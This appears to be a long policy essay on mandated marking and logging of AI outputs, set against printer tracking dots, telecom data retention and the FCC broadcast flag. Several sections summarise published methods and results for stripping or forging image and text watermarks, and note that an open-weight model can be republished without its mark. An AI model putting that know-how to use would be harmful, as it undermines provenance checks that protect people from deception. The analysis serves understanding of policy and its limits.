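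The evidence suggests that the dots solved some cases, probably a small share of the total. Police in several countries obtained the software, and Dutch police confirmed that they used the codes. But in 2005, toner machines produced only about $1 in every $14 of the digitally made counterfeit money passed in the United States, so police had to rely on other evidence for the rest.

The central banks had anticipated this gap. In 1995, when tracing was already in use, Armand told Greenspan that scanners connected to personal computers were potentially a greater threat than copiers. The central banks chose to block counterfeiting at the computer, but the G10 governors did not authorise a system until May 2000. It was ready by March 2004, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). A Federal Reserve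 spokesman told Fox News that it was aimed mostly at personal computers and inkjet printers. The delay matters for any marking requirement, including one for AI watermarks, because a mark can cover a whole industry when it is introduced and still lose most of its value once people have a cheap alternative without it. Blocking did not fully close the gap. The National Research Council judged that such controls deter casual counterfeiters but not a determined hacker, and the digital share of recovered fakes was higher in 2013 than in 2005.

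## Can AI outputs be marked so that the mark lasts?

Marks on AI outputs last well enough to label material that nobody is trying to disguise, but not to catch people who set out to remove them. Researchers have removed nearly all the marks from some kinds of watermarked images without visibly damaging the images, and thoroughly rewriting a text removes its watermark. Printer dots had the advantage that hardly anyone knew about them for years, whereas lawmakers have announced AI marks, so anyone with a reason to avoid them has had plenty of warning.

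### Signed metadata

To attach signed metadata to a picture, a program first computes a digest, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the picture changes. It adds a statement about the picture's origin, such as the name of the tool and the time, and signs the digest and the statement with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has since altered the picture or the statement.

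The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry group that developed it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs use it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes its version as a small signed note recording that the company's Claude model made or processed the file. The European Union's code of practice on marking doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, concluded that no other technology meets the code's terms for metadata.

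The signature makes a false statement hard to forge, but it doesn't keep the statement attached to the picture. A screenshot is a new file with the same picture and none of the metadata. A social media platform may also drop the metadata when it compresses an upload. In both cases, nothing in the new file shows that the original had a credential. Plain text copied out of a chat window can't carry metadata.

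### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark is part of the content, so a screenshot copies it too. A typical image watermark hides a short message, perhaps 32 ones and zeros, by changing many pixels very slightly. The detector reads these bits and compares them with the message it expects. Editing the image damages some of the bits, so the detector has to accept a partial match. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues required 23 of the 32 bits to match in their 2024 conference paper, *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*.

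An unmarked photograph contains no message, so each bit matches by chance half the time, and about one photograph in 100 will reach 23 matches. That error rate is tolerable in an experiment, but a platform that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 10,000. If the platform required 30 matches, it would wrongly flag only about one photograph in 8 million, but a marked picture would go undetected once editing had damaged three bits, instead of ten. A provider that wants a more durable mark must accept more false alarms, or hide a longer or stronger message and risk visibly changing the picture.

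Audio watermarks work on the same principle, with small changes to the sound. They also have to survive being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. A video needs marks in both its pictures and its sound.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several equally good candidates for the next one. United Nations University describes a simple design in which a secret key determines which candidates go on a "green list", and the model picks those more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts how many green-list tokens a text contains.

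Suppose that half of the possible words are favoured at each step. Human writers don't know the key, so they will use favoured words about half the time. Suppose also that the watermarked model uses them 70 percent of the time. The last column of this table gives the chance that an unmarked text would contain at least as many favoured words as the marked one:

| Length of text | Favoured words expected by chance | Favoured words in the marked text | Chance of this many in unmarked text |
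|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 10 | 14 | 1 in 17 |
| 50 words | 25 | 35 | 1 in 300 |
| 200 words | 100 | 140 | 1 in 130 million |

The proportion of favoured words is the same in each row, but the longer text is much stronger evidence. Fourteen heads in 20 coin tosses is not unusual, while 140 heads in 200 tosses practically never happens. If a school used the 20-word test on 1,000 sentences that its pupils had written themselves, it would wrongly flag about 58 as AI-generated.

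Factual writing also weakens the evidence, because the model has fewer free choices. In Anthropic's example, a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work has to follow "Principia" with "Mathematica". Suppose only 50 words in a 200-word text are free choices, and the other 150 happen to split evenly between favoured words and others. The count of favoured words then falls from 140 to 110, and about one in 11 unmarked texts would have at least that many. Computer code and lightly proofread text leave even less room for a watermark.

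Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024, and doesn't use a green list. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the few words before. Each word remains about as likely as it was, but a detector with the key can check whether the text matches the choices the key would have produced. Short texts are still weak evidence, for the same reason as in the table.

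In internal tests, Anthropic found no drop in writing quality from steering a model's word choices, though some critics argued that there must be one. Google DeepMind had earlier used the watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini model, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between responses with and without it. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, said quality suffers only in very short texts. The code accordingly requires a watermark only in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

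### What the laws require

The EU, California and China all require generators to mark their output, but they differ in what they require of the platforms that distribute it. The duties already apply unless the table gives a later date. The California column shows the act as amended by AB 853 in 2025, before SB 1000 extended it to small providers.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
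| Who must mark | Providers of AI generators | Providers of AI generators. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices | Providers of AI generation services |
| Content | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes |
| Who must detect | Providers must offer a detector | Providers must offer a detector. From January 2027, large platforms must check for marks | Platforms must check what users upload |
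| Durability | Robust, as far as technically feasible | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible | No set standard, but a ban on maliciously removing or forging labels |

In the EU, the duty to mark AI outputs comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act. The European Commission (2026) explained in its guidelines on that article that providers must make available both the mark and a means of detecting it. The guidelines exempt spellchecking, minor touch-ups to photographs, source code and very short outputs such as captions. Document summaries need a mark, and so do pictures in which AI has replaced someone's face.

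The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, normally requires signatories to use both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text needs only a watermark. Detectors must be free, although a small provider may charge heavy users. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show national authorities that its own methods are adequate. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

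The code has an ambitious list of edits that a mark should survive. Pictures may be cropped, rotated, compressed, screenshotted, or printed and scanned. Text may be paraphrased, or translated into another language and back. But the duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and providers can test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They must show authorities their documentation on request. In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, had called for stronger public reporting requirements.

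Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, on the day the grace period ended, that the maximum fine for failing to mark is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is a public signal in each file showing which company's detector to use. Without some arrangement like this, someone with a suspicious picture might have to try every company's detector.

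Text can carry a hidden mark without anyone having to tell the reader about it. The EU's separate duty to disclose AI-written text generally applies only to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

California's act requires the hidden mark to convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. This information is easily lost after the content leaves the provider, so from January 2027 AB 853 requires large platforms to look for provenance data in widely adopted formats and let users inspect it, and bars them from knowingly removing it. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks, so metadata will remain easier to lose in Europe, and marking there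 will depend more on the watermark.

China gave platforms labeling duties from the start. If a platform finds the required metadata in an upload, it must label the content as AI-generated. If it finds no metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, it labels the content as possibly generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected. The labels give viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is. The measures require hidden metadata but only encourage watermarks, so the system depends largely on metadata, which a screenshot removes.

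### What survives editing and attack

Image watermarks generally survive ordinary editing much better than AI editing. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Vanishing Watermarks*, hid messages in 500 photographs using three published watermarks, including one from Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative. These watermarks are built to withstand compression, cropping, small rotations and blurring, which typically damage the message without destroying it. After an image generator redrew the photographs with little visible change, the detectors recovered almost none of the messages.

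The marks disappeared even when the researchers did not target them, so someone who uses an AI filter to improve a picture could remove its watermark by accident. The study is only modest evidence about today's commercial services, because it used an old image generator and did not test any large hosted provider's own watermark. Other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact results.

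The 2024 experiments are stronger evidence about deliberate removal. Zhao and colleagues attacked four widely used watermarks that make small changes to pixels, assuming the attacker had only the marked pictures and no access to the key or detector. Their method removed 98 percent of the marks made by RivaGAN, a watermark designed to be resilient, while keeping the pictures close to the originals. It also did better than five earlier methods.

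They proved that the weakness extends to any watermark that changes a picture by no more than a limited amount, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The result depends on a ratio, *r*, which is roughly how far the watermark moved the picture divided by how strongly the attack disturbed it. If a detector wrongly flags a share *e* of unmarked pictures, the share of marked pictures it misses after the attack is at least

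Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *e*) − *r*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve up to a given point. If *r* is 1 and the detector may wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked pictures, it must miss at least 91 percent of the marked ones. If *r* is 3, the minimum falls to 25 percent. A provider can raise *r* with a stronger watermark, but the change to the picture then becomes easier to see.

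The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that change a picture by more than a small amount while keeping it natural, but this is the only exception. Tree-Ring, a watermark that the generator builds into the content of a picture as it creates it, resisted the attack. The provider of a hosted model can use this approach because it controls the generator. However, Tree-Ring might not resist other attacks, and this kind of watermark changes what the picture looks like.

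For text, Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it, but gives no detection rates. In the earlier example, if an editor replaces half of the 200 words, the expected count of favoured words drops from 140 to 120. About one unmarked text in 350 would reach 120, compared with one in 130 million that would reach 140. The same edit would probably weaken a watermark like Claude's more, because each check depends on the few words before it, so a single new word can spoil several checks.

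The EU code lists paraphrasing among the ordinary edits that marks should survive. If a full rewrite always removes the watermark, signatories can meet that part of the code only for light paraphrasing. For full rewrites, they would have to argue that nothing better is feasible yet.

### Forged marks and missing marks

Marking a genuine picture as AI-generated can do as much harm as failing to mark a fake. If someone adds an AI mark to a real photograph of police beating a protester, the police can point to the mark and dismiss the photograph. Signed metadata offers good protection against forged marks, because a forger would need the provider's secret key. But someone can use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool may then attach a valid credential saying that it processed the file, and many viewers will take that to mean the photograph is artificial.

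Watermarks have no signature to protect them, and a forger may be able to copy one from an AI picture to a real picture. The EU code requires signatories to assess how well their marks resist copying and changes that misrepresent where content came from. It doesn't specify how many such attacks a mark must withstand.

Text can carry a misleading mark even if no one forged it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own writing could end up with an AI signature on it. The EU guidelines exempt translation from the marking duty, but Claude marks translations anyway because it generates every word in them. A translated witness statement could therefore test positive even though every fact in it came from the witness. Anthropic cautions that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude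 wrote from text it heavily edited.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture wasn't made by AI while many generators don't mark their output. Suppose that AI made 300 of the 1,000 pictures in a social media feed, that half of these came from generators that add marks, and that four in five marks survive. A detector will find 120 marked pictures. Of the 880 pictures without a detectable mark, 180 are still AI-made, or about 20 percent, compared with 30 percent of the whole feed. If every generator added marks and the same share survived, the 20 percent would fall to about 8 percent.

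Before the law required it, companies had a commercial reason not to mark text. OpenAI dropped an earlier watermark plan after almost 30 percent of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were marked, according to Search Engine Journal. A mandate removes much of this disadvantage because competitors have to add marks too. It can also lead companies to mark output outside its territory. Anthropic is applying its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe. But people who want unmarked output can still use generators that the laws don't cover, much as counterfeiters could use inkjet printers, which didn't print the dots.

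Marking genuine pictures could help more than marking fakes. California's requirement for cameras will let photographers show that a picture came from a real device, and they have a reason to keep that proof attached. Most cameras in use won't have the feature for years, because the requirement covers only devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028. Until then, genuine photographs will usually lack a credential, as fakes may.

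### Public detectors and secret keys

The printer dots depended on secrecy, and once that was lost, anyone could read them. C2PA depends on secrecy much less, because its format is public and only the signing keys are secret. Anyone can read or delete a credential, but a forger still has to obtain a signing key.

A watermark is closer to the dots, because the detector uses a key to find the pattern. Someone who stole the key to a text watermark could check that they had removed every trace of the pattern from an AI text, or add it to a human one. Even if the key stays secret, someone who has altered a marked picture can submit it to a public detector and learn whether the mark is still detectable.

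The EU code accepts this risk for pictures, sound and video. It requires public access to the detector where the public may see the content, and encourages providers to limit how many checks a user can make. For plain text, it allows providers to restrict detection to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, mainly because the results are less reliable. The Commission's guidelines favour detectors that run on a person's own device. This would protect the privacy of people checking sensitive files, but the provider would have no practical way to limit the number of checks.

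Restricting access to the detector wouldn't be enough to protect a weak watermark, since Zhao and colleagues removed the watermarks they tested without using a detector. Secrecy is more useful for text, where a person who can't run the detector can't be sure whether an edited passage still carries a detectable mark.

Providers of hosted models have one advantage over printer manufacturers. If a key leaks, the provider can use a new one for all future output, while printers already in use keep printing the old mark. Changing the key does not protect earlier output. Because the code requires any replacement detector to recognise content marked under the old system, a thief could still use the old key to make human work look like earlier AI output.

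### Marking the tool or the user

The dots identified a particular printer, which sometimes led police to its owner. Most AI marking laws aim only to show that an AI system made or altered something. The EU guidelines state that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator in order to mark content. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its file credential identifies the user. California's act forbids providers' detectors from revealing personal provenance data they find in a file.

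An AI mark of this kind can show a newspaper that a picture of an explosion is artificial, but it can't lead investigators to the person who made the picture. It would therefore have been of little use to the Secret Service in tracing counterfeiters, though it also poses less danger to a whistleblower or a satirist than a serial number does.

The separation depends partly on what other records the provider keeps. California's unique identifier and China's content number are attached to individual outputs. If a provider also records which customer received each output, it can link the output to the customer. WITNESS objected that the EU code's second draft didn't address privacy in its measure on signed metadata, and argued that relying on data protection law alone would lead to inconsistent practice. The final code encourages providers to add details such as the time of creation, but without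 privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks to include personal details, the code recommends putting them in a separate field.

China's measures explicitly connect content to a user in one situation, when a provider supplies it without a visible label. The provider may do this if the user asks for unlabelled content and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

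## Who else uses the records that a mandate creates?

Once a feature starts producing records, people find uses for them that its sponsors never mentioned. European police also used a system for tracing counterfeit banknotes to trace other documents, and US judges have ordered OpenAI to give tens of millions of stored ChatGPT logs to copyright holders suing it. Secondary use means using a mandated capability, or its records, for a purpose other than the one that justified it. Some secondary uses are beneficial, but people are more exposed the more a record contains and the longer someone keeps it.

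### Europol's register of printer codes

By 2000 Europol was working on a register of codes from colour copiers. In 2003 EU governments agreed to fund a centre that, according to a document quoted in *Tracking dots in printers*, would also hold personal data on people and companies connected with the codes.

The register changed how tracing worked. Originally, police sent a code to the manufacturer, which told them when and where it had sold the machine and sometimes who had bought it. Müller, an officer in the Czech police's forgery department, and Musil, a forensic expert, explain in *Vývoj technické ochrany proti padělání listin* that if a code was already in the register, Europol could answer immediately without contacting the industry. Tracing a printer once therefore made later requests about it easier, and removed a point at which someone outside the police might have questioned them.

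According to Müller and Musil, Europol received 222 requests in 2007, of which 85 concerned documents, 71 euro notes and 66 other currencies. This supports the claim in *Tracking dots in printers* that Europol handled more requests about documents than about forged euros, but requests about money of all kinds made up 62 percent of the total. The figures are second-hand, and Europol's *Annual Report 2007* (2008) describes the agency's work on forged euros and payment cards without mentioning printer codes.

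Müller and Musil don't say what the 85 documents were, so it's unclear how far these uses were from the system's original purpose. Tracing a forged identity card would be much closer to it than tracing an anonymous leaflet. They describe one case from 2008 that had nothing to do with money. Someone had printed extra ballot papers for a postal election in a Czech doctors' organisation, listing names the election commission had not put forward. Investigators used the code to trace the printer, which helped them find the culprit, and the organisation had to hold the election again.

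Few people would object to that use, but no known law allowed it or ruled out others, and police could have traced a pamphlet against the government in the same way. Ukraine and Turkey were among the countries that asked Europol for help most often, and Europol's instructors helped train Russian police. Neither account describes police using the codes against a dissident, though the system's secrecy would have made such a case hard to discover.

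Secondary use grew even though many police forces neglected the codes. Czech police had used them to identify about 200 printers since 1993, but checked a code only three times in 2008. Müller and Musil compared this to finding fingerprints at a crime scene and not collecting them.

### Did the dots identify Reality Winner?

The best-known story about the dots is probably the arrest of Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2017 she printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to the news site The Intercept. There is no public evidence that the dots contributed to her arrest, although The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* states that they "helped to sink" her.

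The pages that The Intercept published did carry the dots, and outside experts decoded the printing date and the printer's serial number from them, but the FBI had already arrested Winner by then. The FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement it used to justify the arrest, cites other evidence. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out. The NSA's computer records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the news site. Investigators could still have read the dots before the arrest, because a journalist had given the government a copy to check that it was genuine.

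The dots may have confirmed this, but investigators didn't need them. The case is better evidence that ordinary logs can identify a person. A record of who printed what narrowed the search to six people, and a second record narrowed it to one. The dots could at most have identified a printer, which several colleagues might have shared.

### What the AI Act's logs contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor a product after it goes on sale, and supervise it in use.

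The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that compares faces on security cameras with a list of wanted people. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The act doesn't require a log of faces that matched nobody, so most passers-by needn't be recorded. For a recruitment tool, the provider has to work out whether the log needs an applicant's whole CV or just a reference number.

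Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The act sets no maximum period. A national authority that gives reasons can demand a provider's logs without going to court.

Article 26 also obliges deployers to cooperate with the authorities. Deployers must tell people when a system in one of the listed sensitive uses makes or assists decisions about them, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A rejected job applicant who knows software was involved has a reason to ask for the records.

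Because of the postponement, none of these logging duties applies before December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms.

### The EU's earlier retention law

The Data Retention Directive is the closest legal precedent. The EU adopted it in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. Police could use the records to investigate serious crime. The directive did not cover what people said or wrote.

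The EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in April 2014, after the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged it. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But they found that the directive interfered with privacy far more than it needed to, for several reasons:

- It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime and those with a duty of professional secrecy.
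- It did not define which officials could see the data or for which offences, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.
- It set the same range of retention periods for all data, whether or not the data was useful.
- It did not require strong enough security, guarantee that companies would destroy the data afterwards, or require them to store it within the EU.

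The AI Act's logging duties are much narrower than the directive's. They apply to particular systems, and their main purpose is to let people check those systems. Like the directive, however, the act lets authorities see records without a judge's approval, and it leaves the maximum retention period to other laws. The court's objections would apply more strongly to a law that made every chatbot provider store everyone's conversations for the police, because conversations reveal far more than a list of telephone calls.

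### What has happened to stored conversations

AI companies already keep many conversations without a logging mandate, partly so that users can return to them. The history of these conversations shows who asks for records once they exist, but not whether a mandate would increase the number of records.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it, so the order overrode the choices of users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended that September.

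The publishers also wanted to read conversations. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them. They were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded ChatGPT's business and education customers and companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, so the exposed conversations came from ordinary consumers.

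OpenAI proposed searching the sample and producing only the conversations that involved the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang refused. Other conversations could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. In December she declined to reconsider, saying that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk under the protections in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

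According to National Law Review, Wang relied on three safeguards. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the material.

These safeguards are substantial but imperfect. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, the sample contained one in 1,000, and someone with 1,000 conversations had about a 63 percent chance of having at least one included. Removing names works less well on conversations than on tables of data, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their own words. Someone who asks for help with a letter about a dispute at a small village school may be easy to recognise without a name.

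In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more records, output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Those logs could show how often the model copied text before the filter, which would be hard to establish otherwise.

Police want such records too. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from prompts they had already seen. As with the printer dots, the police start with the text and work back to the person. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes an August 2026 Washington Post article that described chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data".

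Outsiders can also get records without any legal demand. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the exposure, but it is unclear whether anyone else had found the database first. Contractors may also expose records. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

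### The case for keeping logs

The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, show why people harmed in an incident may need these records. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed five students and an education assistant at a school there. OpenAI has confirmed that it had banned an account linked to the shooter for violent content in June 2025, but a second account stayed active. Victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company in California for negligence. Without these records, they would have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what it knew.

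OpenAI asked the court to keep the shooter's chats sealed. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused, and that the court was due to release the chats on 8 December with narrow redactions. OpenAI had argued for secrecy partly on the basis of the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that restricts when companies can disclose conversations. Lee, a lawyer, therefore goes too far in concluding that a company can disclose them at its "sole discretion".

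Logs are also useful in less serious cases. Hugging Face could reconstruct the July attack on its systems because it had kept logs. An auditor checking whether a recruitment tool treats older applicants unfairly needs a record of many decisions, since a single rejection proves little.

But these uses require different records. The auditor needs applicants' ages, their scores and the software version, and rarely needs to read private messages. The Tumbler Ridge families need the messages, but only from a few accounts. The strongest case is therefore for routine logs of what a system did and who was responsible. A duty to keep everyone's full conversations would help in some investigations, but it would also expose those conversations to later lawsuits, police requests and theft.

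### Which safeguards help against whom

Short retention, hashing, encryption and a requirement for a court order each protect records from different people. A company hashes a record by replacing its text with a digest, a code computed from the text that nobody can turn back into the text. An investigator who already has a suspicious message can compute its digest and look for a match, but can't browse other people's messages.

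| Safeguard | Against a thief | Against police | Against an opponent in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Leaves less to steal | Limits how far back they can look | Works until a court orders the company to preserve data |
| Hashing | Hides long texts, but a thief can guess short ones | Lets them confirm a text they have, but not read others | Same as for police |
| Encryption | Works unless the thief also gets the key | Little help if the company holds the key | Little help if the company holds the key |
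| Access only by court order | None | Makes them persuade a judge first | Little, because litigants can get court orders |

Hashing protects data poorly when there are few possible values. An ordinary computer can quickly try all billion possibilities for a nine-digit identity number. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Hashing also makes a log much less useful, because nobody can tell from digests what an agent was trying to do. It is more useful for detecting tampering. If each entry includes a digest of the one before, a company can't delete an entry undetected, because the deletion breaks the chain.

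Encryption keeps the full text available for an investigation, but someone must hold the key. If the company holds it, a court can order the company to decrypt the log. If decryption also requires a key from an independent body, a thief or curious employee can't read the log with the company's key alone, though a judge could still order both organizations to cooperate.

Requiring a court order for access to the records would answer one of the objections to the Data Retention Directive. It would have done little to protect ChatGPT users' privacy in the copyright case, where two judges considered it and still ordered disclosure.

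Deletion is the only one of these safeguards that works against everyone, because nobody can steal or demand a record that no longer exists. But it has to happen before a dispute begins, and it also removes evidence that victims may need. A job applicant rejected in January who complains in September could find that the employer lawfully deleted the log in July. Keeping a sparse record of the decision for longer, and deleting the full text much sooner, would protect that applicant without storing everyone's words for years.

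## What happens when the regulated software is open source?

Users can remove a required feature from open-source software. Anyone who has the source code, the human-readable text of a program, can delete the lines that carry out the requirement and rebuild the program. The FCC faced this problem in 2003, when it required television receivers to obey the broadcast flag. Open-weight AI models now raise the same problem. On present evidence, a determined user can remove a watermark from such a model, and the American shutdown bill may not cover a company that only publishes weights.

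### A flag that did nothing by itself

The broadcast flag was a short string of bits sent with a digital television programme. Broadcasters did not scramble the programme, so any digital receiver could show it, and the flag had an effect only if the receiver looked for it. Once a device found the flag, the FCC order that created the scheme, *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), let it send the programme only to certain outputs. These included encrypted digital connections, approved recorders, ordinary analogue sockets and, on computers, an unprotected digital output at roughly DVD quality. Viewers could still record programmes for themselves, because the FCC was targeting redistribution over the internet.

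A receiver that ignored the flag would still have worked, and its owner might have preferred it because it could save a programme in any format and send it anywhere. The scheme therefore depended on every new receiver complying, and the FCC applied it to any device with a broadcast television tuner, including computers. The order also required companies that sold demodulators, the parts that turn a radio signal back into data, to get a written promise from each buyer. The buyer had to promise either to put the parts only in devices that followed the rules or to sell them only to someone who had made the same promise. Manufacturers expected the flag to cost them very little, since they could reuse copy protection developed for pay television.

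Unlike the broadcast flag, encryption stops a receiver from showing a programme unless it has the key. The FCC rejected encryption because it would have made existing digital sets useless and, by some estimates, an agreed system was several years away. Under the flag, existing sets kept working because they ignored it. The FCC wanted to act while there were still few such sets, although it admitted that mass copying of high-definition programmes was not yet practical. By one estimate, uploading a one-hour programme could take up to four days.

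### Why the flag needed a robustness rule

Making receivers check for the flag would have achieved little if owners could easily turn the check off. The FCC therefore added a robustness rule, which requires a device to resist its user's attempts to remove or bypass a mandated feature. Film studios and five technology companies wanted protection that experts could not defeat, but the FCC required only that an "ordinary user" with "generally-available tools" could not defeat it. The FCC counted screwdrivers and soldering irons among these tools, but also debuggers and decompilers, which programmers use to examine software and take it apart.

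An open-source program can't meet even this lower standard if its users can change it with a text editor. The program most at risk was GNU Radio, free software that turned an ordinary computer into a radio receiver. The lawyer Eben Moglen pointed out in *Free Software Matters* that while the FCC was considering the rule, GNU Radio could already decode American digital television with an antenna and a fast converter to turn the signal into numbers. In a presentation on the project, the Free Software Foundation (2002) warned that no open-source software could meet the robustness requirements.

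If GNU Radio's developers had added code to check for the flag and refuse to save an unprotected copy if the flag was present, a user could have deleted that code and rebuilt the program. EFF's *FNPRM Comments* (2004) argued that ordinary users would be able to do this, since most users already built GNU Radio from its source code. The developers couldn't have stopped users from changing the program without withholding some of the code.

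The studios replied that many open-source programs, such as firewalls, provide good security. EFF (2004) answered that the robustness rule, unlike a firewall, which serves the computer's owner, would secure the computer against its owner. This distinction is convincing and explains why other FCC requirements had caused less trouble. GNU Radio could have added closed captions, for example, because no rule required it to prevent users from removing them. EFF acknowledged that an open-source program might be able to enforce a restriction that relied on a secret, such as an encryption key, but an unencrypted broadcast involves no such secret.

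Nobody settled whether the rule covered GNU Radio. The rule defined a demodulator as a "component, or set of components", and the FCC had not adopted the studios' draft wording, which expressly mentioned software. The studios still maintained that the rule covered GNU Radio. In Linux Journal's *An Interview with Eric Blossom*, the project's lead developer said GNU Radio was narrowly exempt if "component" meant hardware, but had a problem if it meant software. A columnist in TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* thought the answer might depend on use, and that the rule would apply once someone recorded a broadcast on a hard disk.

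The FCC's technical advisers had told it that cheap radios running free, modifiable software would "present a new issue for regulators", according to a passage Blossom (2003) posted to the GNU Radio mailing list in *FCC TAC commentary on GNU Radio*. When the agency adopted the broadcast flag rule, it asked for further comments on open-source receivers. The D.C. Circuit vacated the rule weeks before it was due to take effect, as Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* reported. Both sides had argued about how the rule would affect open-source software, but its actual effect was never observed.

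### Was a weak lock worth having?

The two sides also disagreed about whether the flag would have stopped copying. The studios compared it to a door lock, which is worth having even though some burglars can pick it. They argued that most viewers would never tamper with their receivers, so the flag would act as a "speed bump". The FCC agreed and pointed to DVDs. Software for breaking DVD copy protection was freely available online, but studios had earned a record $11.6 billion from DVD sales and rentals in 2002, according to a letter from a computer industry coalition.

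Critics answered that one person who removed the flag and uploaded the programme could supply everyone else. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument after the court's ruling. EFF added that people could copy programmes without tampering with a receiver, by using the analogue output, the lower-quality digital output or any receiver sold before July 2005.

A weak lock does some good when each person has to break it separately, but much less when one person can break it and share the result with everyone. The FCC was trying to prevent that kind of sharing, so the critics had the better argument about the technology. But the DVD figures show that an industry can prosper while its copy protection is broken, probably because many people will pay for a convenient legal copy.

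This distinction also applies to AI. If all users had to remove the watermark from an image generator themselves, many wouldn't bother. But one person can remove it and publish the altered model, which lets others produce unmarked images without special skill.

### Broadcasters turned to encryption

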